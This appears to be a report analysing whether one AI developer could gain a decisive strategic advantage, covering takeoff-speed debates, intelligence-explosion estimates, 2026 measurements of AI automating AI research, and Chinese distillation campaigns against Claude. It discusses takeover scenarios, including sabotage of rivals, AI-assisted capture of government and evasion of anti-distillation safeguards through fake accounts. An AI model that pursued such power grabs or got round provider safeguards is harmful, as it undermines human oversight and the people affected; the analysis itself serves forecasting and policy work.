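In early 2021 he published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), which explains that his conclusion from the model had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, the leader is 50 ideas ahead of each rival. If a rival gains 100 ideas a year, it is six months behind. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up the same 50 ideas in 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need a lead of 500 ideas.

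Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This is what happens when each project keeps everything to itself and relies on its own discoveries, and it matches the constant time lead in the table above.

But suppose that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind providing 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushing the rear car just as hard. The front car still gets slightly further ahead in distance, but the time between the cars falls sharply, because the wind speeds up both at once and the rear car can cover the gap much more quickly.

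Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. Other things being equal, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He kept his estimate of how long a lead had to be, and still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. The 30% figure was a guess and doesn't come from the model.

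### Christiano and Hanson against a single winner

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose forecast was Kokotajlo's starting point, expects very fast change but doubts that one project would be far ahead of the others when it came. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration spread more widely was more likely than a breakthrough inside a small group. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

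His main reason is that a slightly worse AI usually comes before a better one and is already worth a lot of money. If someone could train an AI able to take over the world, someone else could probably have made enormous profits by spending half as much, six months earlier, on a weaker AI that could still transform the economy. The leader would then face rivals with AI nearly as good as its own.

In an exchange of messages with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought projects could leap ahead most easily in fields where people had spent little (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Computer Go, for example, improved suddenly when DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He thought that once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, pulling ahead would be hard, though still possible. But if total research spending jumped from $100 billion over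 all previous years to $1 trillion in a single year, that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano made an exception for major powers. The review quotes him agreeing that one of them might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replied that a small organisation might take control of a large one. He imagined a company using its AI to assist with lobbying and activism, and gaining power over the American government without fighting it.

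The economist Robin Hanson made a related case in a 2008 blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

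Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies the same reasoning to intelligence, which he thinks consists mostly of many fairly specific tools. If he is right, no single secret would put one project far ahead. Leaks and shared standards would also help competitors keep up with the leading project.

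Like Christiano, Hanson expects growth to accelerate. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition in the next few centuries and may then double every few months or faster. But he expects many firms and countries to share in this growth. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson points out that three things are rare: very large single advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A technology with all three properties would be rarer still. He gives much less than a 1% chance to a scenario in which such an AI also changes its goals radically without its owners noticing.

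### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky expects a fast, local increase in capability, which he calls "foom". By "fast" he means weeks or hours, according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. If he is right, a head start of a few weeks could be enough for the first developer's lead to last.

He thought Engelbart's team was a poor comparison because its improvements did too little to increase the team's ability to make further improvements. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the mind that did the designing. He also thought the AI's improvements would stay inside the project. AI systems in 2008 had such different designs that a discovery in one was hard to transfer to another, so each system would have to do most of its own learning.

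Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano was that a slightly worse AI might have far less than slightly worse effects. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom sets off others. If each one sets off 0.999 more on average, after 10,000 rounds the reaction has fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original strength. If the average is 1.001, it is about 22,000 times as strong. Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement could have a similar threshold, with very little happening just below it and an explosion just above. He also points to chimpanzees, which in his view have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of our effect on the world.

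Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for the kind of usefulness humans have. AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't rule out a threshold.

Some of the arguments from 2008 now look weak on both sides. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, yet today's language models get much of their ability from training a general architecture on huge amounts of text. Yudkowsky's claim about incompatible designs also looks weak, since the leading companies now use similar designs and developers can train one model on another's answers.

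Christiano's predictions have held up best so far. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would improve gradually until they made programming much faster, and that investment in AI would rise quickly. Both have happened, and the leading companies are still close together. Yudkowsky can answer that no AI has reached his threshold yet, which may be true. He also told Christiano that he wouldn't be very surprised if coding AI stagnated for five years or leapt forward in two, so the smooth progress since then is only weak evidence against him.

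### The leader's private share of progress

Whether one project could pull away depends on how much of its progress its rivals also get. Suppose that two companies start level and the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 700 are public and 300 are its own secrets. The follower gains only the 700 public ideas. After a year it is 300 ideas behind, and at 700 ideas a year it would need about five months to make up the difference. If 30% of the leader's new ideas stay secret, its time lead therefore grows by about five months a year, however fast progress is. The lead grows by about 40 days a year if 10% stay secret, and by a year each year if 50% do.

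This gives a rough test of Kokotajlo's guess that 30% would be enough. By his standard, a decisive lead is three years when progress is 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times as fast. Starting level, the leader would need this long to build one:

| Leader's private share | Progress 10 times as fast | Progress 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.7 years |
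| 30% | 7 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3 years | Under 4 months |

In a takeoff lasting several years, a 30% share would be enough if progress ran at 100 times the speed, but probably not at 10 times, because rivals and governments would then have seven years to respond. Faster progress helps the leader here only by making a shorter time lead decisive.

The table's assumption that the follower discovers nothing for itself favors the leader. If the follower found equally valuable secrets at the same rate, no lead would develop. It might also find the same secrets, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography. The small gaps between the leading American companies suggest that none of them has yet made enough exclusive discoveries to gain a large lead.

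But the table assumes the leader's private share never changes. A company whose AI did most of its research would make more discoveries as the AI improved, while human researchers elsewhere carried on at their usual pace, so the company's share would rise. Selling that AI to outside researchers would speed them up and bring the share back down, but refusing to sell would cost the company money it might need to stay ahead. It could instead sell access to its AI for other work and keep its best research system for itself. How far its share could rise would then depend on how much that system sped up the company's research.

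## Estimating how much AI would speed up its own development

A company that kept its best research system to itself would pull away from its rivals only if that system made its research much faster than theirs. Nobody has measured this effect well. Forecasts of what would happen once AI did all of a company's AI research range from a short-lived speedup to ten years of progress in one year.

Most of these forecasts concern a software intelligence explosion, which would need no extra chips. "Software" here includes training methods, model designs, training data and the programs that let a model use tools. AI could also design better chips, but factories take years to build, while a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

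### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better at AI research, they add to a company's research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which expand the workforce further.

AI could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands the leading companies employ. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on an AI research task that would take a person a working day. If a model could do such work as well as an expert, OpenAI's chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a likely range of 2 million to 200 million.

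This estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a less favourable case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the first such model had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

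Even a huge workforce would give only a single jump in speed if each further improvement were much harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings need:

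| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if they triple each time | Time taken | Papers needed if they rise by half each time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers triples, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. When it rises by half, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling of efficiency takes three quarters as long as the one before. The second case would reach infinite efficiency after eight months if it continued without limit, so something would have to stop it before then.

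### The returns parameter, r

Researchers summarise this balance between workforce and difficulty in one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If all the research ever done on AI software doubled and the software became four times as good (two doublings), r would be 2.

To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The AI workforce has also doubled since the last doubling began, so it does the same amount of work in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

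Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time to become 32 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | About 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | About 105 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | About 73 days |

Even at r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today from better software and more chips combined. A company could therefore make very fast progress for a year without an intelligence explosion. The value of r matters more after that year, when progress at 0.7 has become very slow and progress at 1.4 has long since reached whatever limits exist.

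### Estimates of r

People have been improving AI software for decades, so r can be estimated by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

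Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures twice. The data covered only efficiency, so they allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after a model's main training and up to another doubling for new abilities. That gave a best guess for r of 1 to 4. But chips also became far more plentiful during the years the data covered, which may explain some of the software progress. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips would stay fixed, so they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values of r below 1 as well as above it.

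A newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Only one of the three has a 90% range entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation.

That calculation depends on an odd result in the data, that the rate of discovery rises with the number of researchers to the power 1.4, so ten times as many researchers would make discoveries 25 times as fast. Most economists assume a power of 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If the power were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. With r at 1.2, the bottom of the range, it would take about three years. But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, and millions of new AI researchers would probably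 make even the first doubling much faster.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far such an explosion would go. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20%. Davidson is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

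### Experiments need chips

The main objection to all these estimates is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A researcher with a promising new training method has to train a model to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. Twenty million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, written σ, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely replace experiments, perhaps by designing each one better. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, like cooks and ovens, and extra cooks soon stop helping. In this example, compute stays fixed and the two inputs matter equally at the start:

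| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

At σ = 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the research effort. If experiments counted for only a tenth of the total at the start, the limit would be a tenfold increase. A shortage of compute might therefore allow a large burst of progress and still prevent a runaway.

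Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute can probably substitute for employees. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible.

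But the biggest models also grew enormously, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the leading models. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than salaries. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments does not speed up progress.

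The data cannot show which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the result, but an error that changed over time could invalidate the second estimate. Outsiders disagree about the ratio even for a single company in a single year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

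Eth and Davidson have two main replies to the objection. First, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Second, researchers can learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Both replies are weaker than they look. Better software lets a company train a better leading model on the same chips, so an experiment at the new frontier may need as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers could learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but they would get that increase only once. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. That seems possible,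 since it is a skill like any other, but nobody has shown that they would.

If experiments turn out to limit the pace of AI research, a leader with AGI and few chips might gain little over a follower with weaker AI and many more chips.

### Training time and the work only people can do

Leading models can take three months or more to train, so any loop that needed a new model each time would be slow. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much compute. Improvements made after the main training run take less time still. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

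Any research task that AI cannot do would be a stricter limit. If people had to do 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of software progress for this reason. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In this example, greater efficiency would not raise the 20-fold limit, but an AI that learned to do four fifths of the remaining human work would raise it to 100-fold. Most of the historical estimates of r measure efficiency, so they are of little use for predicting how fast the human share would shrink.

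### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on AI's contribution to AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told reporters that the company saw signs that AI progress would speed up in the coming years (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, though it was also urging an industry-wide pause.

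Neither code figure measures how much faster research became, because researchers also choose what to study, wait for experiments, interpret results and find out why training runs failed. If they spend 40% of their time writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast, a job that used to take 100 hours takes 65, so they are about 1.5 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, they would be only about 1.7 times as productive. People also write programs they would once have thought not worth the trouble, so the increase in code can overstate the increase in useful work.

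Anthropic's measure of autonomous work is more informative. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If that 26% took people no time and AI gave no help with the rest, staff would get through about 1.35 times as much work. The same calculation with the 80% code figure would give five times as much. The true gain is probably higher than 1.35 times, because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely.

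Survey estimates fall in between. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, while Anthropic's figure for its own staff, published with Claude Mythos Preview, was about 4 times. If both are accurate, a company's private access to its best model might already make its researchers two or three times as productive as other technical workers. But the two groups do different jobs, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

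Even a real fourfold gain in productivity would speed up research less than fourfold, because staff would still have to wait for experiments. At σ = 1 in the example above, four times the labour produces twice the research effort. The models also often fail at complicated debugging, although they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimisation problem. GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

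### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Three numbers have to multiply to more than 1:

- how much the software improves for a given increase in research effort, which is essentially r;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when the software improves.

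They set the first at 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability in points on Epoch's index. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means that each extra point must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. From the gains engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. The loop would then have about 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it is getting stronger.

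If the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace of 14 points a year, researchers would be about 3.3 times as productive after a year if each point raised their productivity by 9%, and about 7 times as productive if each point raised it by 15%.

The conclusion that the loop is still too weak could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. But they also list estimates that efficiency for leading models grows anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If their other numbers stayed the same, 10-fold growth would lower the threshold from 15% to 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Growth of 2.5-fold would raise it to 18%.

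Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company thinks AI models that do research are worth the chips they take from experiments. But if the extra effort produced only the usual rate of progress, r would be lower than it seemed. AI companies could help settle this by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI models that do research, and how much progress each year's spending produces.

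Forecasts of when the loop might become strong enough rely mostly on extending trends. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues tentatively project that if this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take people several months. An AI that can complete such projects might still be unable to choose good ones.

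Whether a lead lasts depends more on the leader's speed relative to its rivals than on its speed alone. Suppose that five equal companies each make a fifth of all discoveries. If one doubles its speed and the others stay the same, its share rises to a third, just above the 30% that Kokotajlo guessed would be enough. If it becomes ten times as fast, its share rises to about 70%. But if all five double their speed, the shares do not change. Since the leading American companies have models of similar quality and all use them in research, the present situation looks closest to this last case.

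### When the acceleration stops

Software running on a fixed set of chips cannot improve forever, because there is some best possible use of those chips. As software approached that ceiling, r would fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the ceiling should lie just above human ability, since humans were only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Companies will also probably train the first AI researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

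Nobody knows how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relies on guesses about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, which one author collected from various people and had others review. In a later discussion, he agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the model's range and that very dramatic explosions deserved more probability than the model gave them.

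The height of the ceiling on software quality largely determines how far ahead the leader would be at its peak. Suppose that software improves at Chan and colleagues' rates and that a follower takes the same path as the leader six months later. If the ceiling is a thousand times today's software quality, the leader will be about 90 times ahead when it gets there, and if the ceiling is a million times today's quality, it will be more than 50,000 times ahead. In both cases the follower reaches the ceiling six months later.

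Progress could also stall well below its ultimate limit. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and so to cause "growth spurts". If two necessary steps each use half of the computation and AI makes one of them need almost none, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at other work, because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster but not whether a business plan is good. A leader could then be far ahead in AI research but only modestly ahead in everything it could sell.

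In the online discussion mentioned earlier, Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about what a leader could do before its followers reached the same ceiling. Davidson expected that building up robots and factories would take long enough for the followers to reach it too.

Kokotajlo replied that this build-up would overlap with the software explosion. In the *AI 2027* scenario, when the leader's research runs 100 times as fast as it would with people alone, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. He argued that by the time the follower had comparable AI, the leader's industrial build-up would have given it more than half of the world's productive capital, measured by its usefulness for further growth. The leader could then stop trading with the others and outgrow them.

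Davidson agreed that a leader who got that far within six months would win, but he doubted that machines and factories could double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. At one doubling every three months, a leader's capital would quadruple in six months, which would take it from a fifth of the world's capital to half if no one else's capital grew. A company that started with 1% would need its capital to double about every four weeks to reach half in the same time. Davidson thought such speeds were more plausible if AGI arrived later, because robotics would have had more time to improve.

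Kokotajlo's fastest scenario does not rely on ordinary factories. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic machines within three months, using thousands of existing laboratories to run experiments, at between 5% and 50%. Davidson accepted that the chance was above 5%.

Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader might keep its rivals from reaching the ceiling for years by using its few months to sabotage their projects. The outcome would depend on how large the software explosion was, how close the nearest rival was, and whether the leader dared to try.

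## Estimating how much rivals could copy

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research. It can copy some of it, which is usually cheaper and faster than inventing it. An advance in AI can reach rivals in seven main ways:

| Channel | How fast it works | Could the leader close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Weeks to a year | Yes, by not publishing |
| Open-weight release | The same day | Yes, by not releasing the model |
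| Seeing that something works | Months | Only by hiding what its AI can do |
| Distillation | Weeks to months | Partly, while it sells the model |
| Staff changing employers | Months to two years | Partly |
| Theft | Hours or days to copy a model | Probably not yet, against the most capable states |
| Independent rediscovery | Months to years | No |

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017. A year later, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was based on it. Leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese companies also seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly.

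Staff are harder to control. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released its first Claude model about two years later. A company can pay people to stay, but California, where most leading companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. A company could also divide up its secrets so that nobody knows them all, but researchers work more slowly when they cannot talk to one another.

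Even a leader that closed every other channel could not stop rediscovery without stopping its rivals' research. Its rivals read the same published papers and work on the same problems, so they often find the same answers.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to work through problems in long chains of thought. It also showed that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each answer. OpenAI kept the details of the method secret and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

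DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8% and the finished version of o1 scored 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

DeepSeek learned from o1 that the approach worked and was worth using scarce chips on, but it still had to find a method. Its paper describes two failed attempts. One scored each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible steps much as a Go program searches through moves.

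A simpler method worked. DeepSeek took its own base model, V3, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The training algorithm, which compared several answers to the same problem, was one DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. This training alone raised the AIME score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71%, without any worked examples of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples at the start and about 800,000 later, most of which its own models had written.

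American officials think DeepSeek also copied from OpenAI. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, quotes the committee's 2025 conclusion that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3 on other models' answers, but that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

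Both accounts could be partly right. Distillation may have improved V3 or supplied some of R1's early examples. But OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which would have made that reasoning hard to copy, and other researchers soon used DeepSeek's published method to get similar effects in small models. Alibaba and Google also released early reasoning models before the end of 2024. OpenAI's lead with o1 probably closed mainly because the company showed that the approach worked and competent rivals then developed their own versions.

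R1 caught up with o1, but OpenAI had already announced a better model, o3, in December. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, estimates that the gap on Epoch's index grew from about 3 points when R1 came out to about 9 by November 2025.

DeepSeek also tested distillation by training a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, in two ways. The model scored 47% on AIME when trained with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% when trained on R1's answers, which was still below R1's score. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower that relies on distillation can therefore get close to the leader cheaply, but it needs its own research to overtake the leader.

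### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

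Later accusations involved much larger numbers. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

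| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. OpenAI has made similar complaints, including one that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

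The US government has supported the companies. In April, a White House memo accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

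None of the six companies replied to requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In June, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, had told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that distillation was a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method. It objects to fake accounts and breaches of its terms, which Tian's reply does not address.

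Outsiders cannot check the counts, and Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it sells Claude and lobbies for tighter limits on China's access to chips. The counts also include some exchanges that nobody used for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges.

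Even so, the volumes are very large compared with what a developer needs. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 190 times the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used in the main round of R1's training on worked answers. Training a model to carry out long tasks takes more data, and many of the exchanges may have been useless, but blocking 90% of a campaign that size might still leave the follower with enough.

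It is much harder to estimate how far behind Chinese companies would be without distillation. Anthropic's policy paper argues that they have stayed close through talent, distillation and loopholes in the chip controls, and that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping the distillation and closing the loopholes. The present gap is roughly four to eight months, and the paper does not show how much of the increase would come from stopping distillation. As SCSP notes, benchmark scores cannot separate what a company copied from what it worked out for itself.

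ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, might provide a comparison with the companies accused of distilling rivals' models. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. But ByteDance also differs from the accused companies in its money, chips and data, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of distillation.

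Rivals can also use the leader's model for their own research and engineering. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and to research new model designs. A leader that sells access to a model able to do AI research is selling research labour to its rivals, even if they never train on the model's answers.

### What the crackdown has achieved

Anthropic now blocks requests that look like distillation, requires some users who look suspicious to prove their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training. These defences have had some effect. Z.ai stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

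The same thing happened on a larger scale in the autumn. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). One of the article's sources said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have done the same. So the crackdown has caused some delay, but it has mostly sent distillers to other companies' models. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in November, so later delays will be hard to attribute to the safeguards alone.

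Companies also have to balance preventing misuse against giving customers easy access, as Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate. The September advisory suggests secretly giving altered answers to suspected distillers, but honest customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers. Stricter account checks do little about conversations that a follower buys from someone else. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as hard to stop.

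The crackdown is weak largely because several companies sell models of similar quality, so a distiller needs only one of them to have poor defences. If one developer were far ahead of all the others, nobody else would be selling anything as good, so how much leaked would depend on that developer's own defences.

### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers

Britain tried to keep its technology at home during the Industrial Revolution. From 1719 the law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and a worker who ignored an order to return could lose the right to inherit property in Britain. Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk in 1750, and extended the ban to cotton and linen in 1774. It lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

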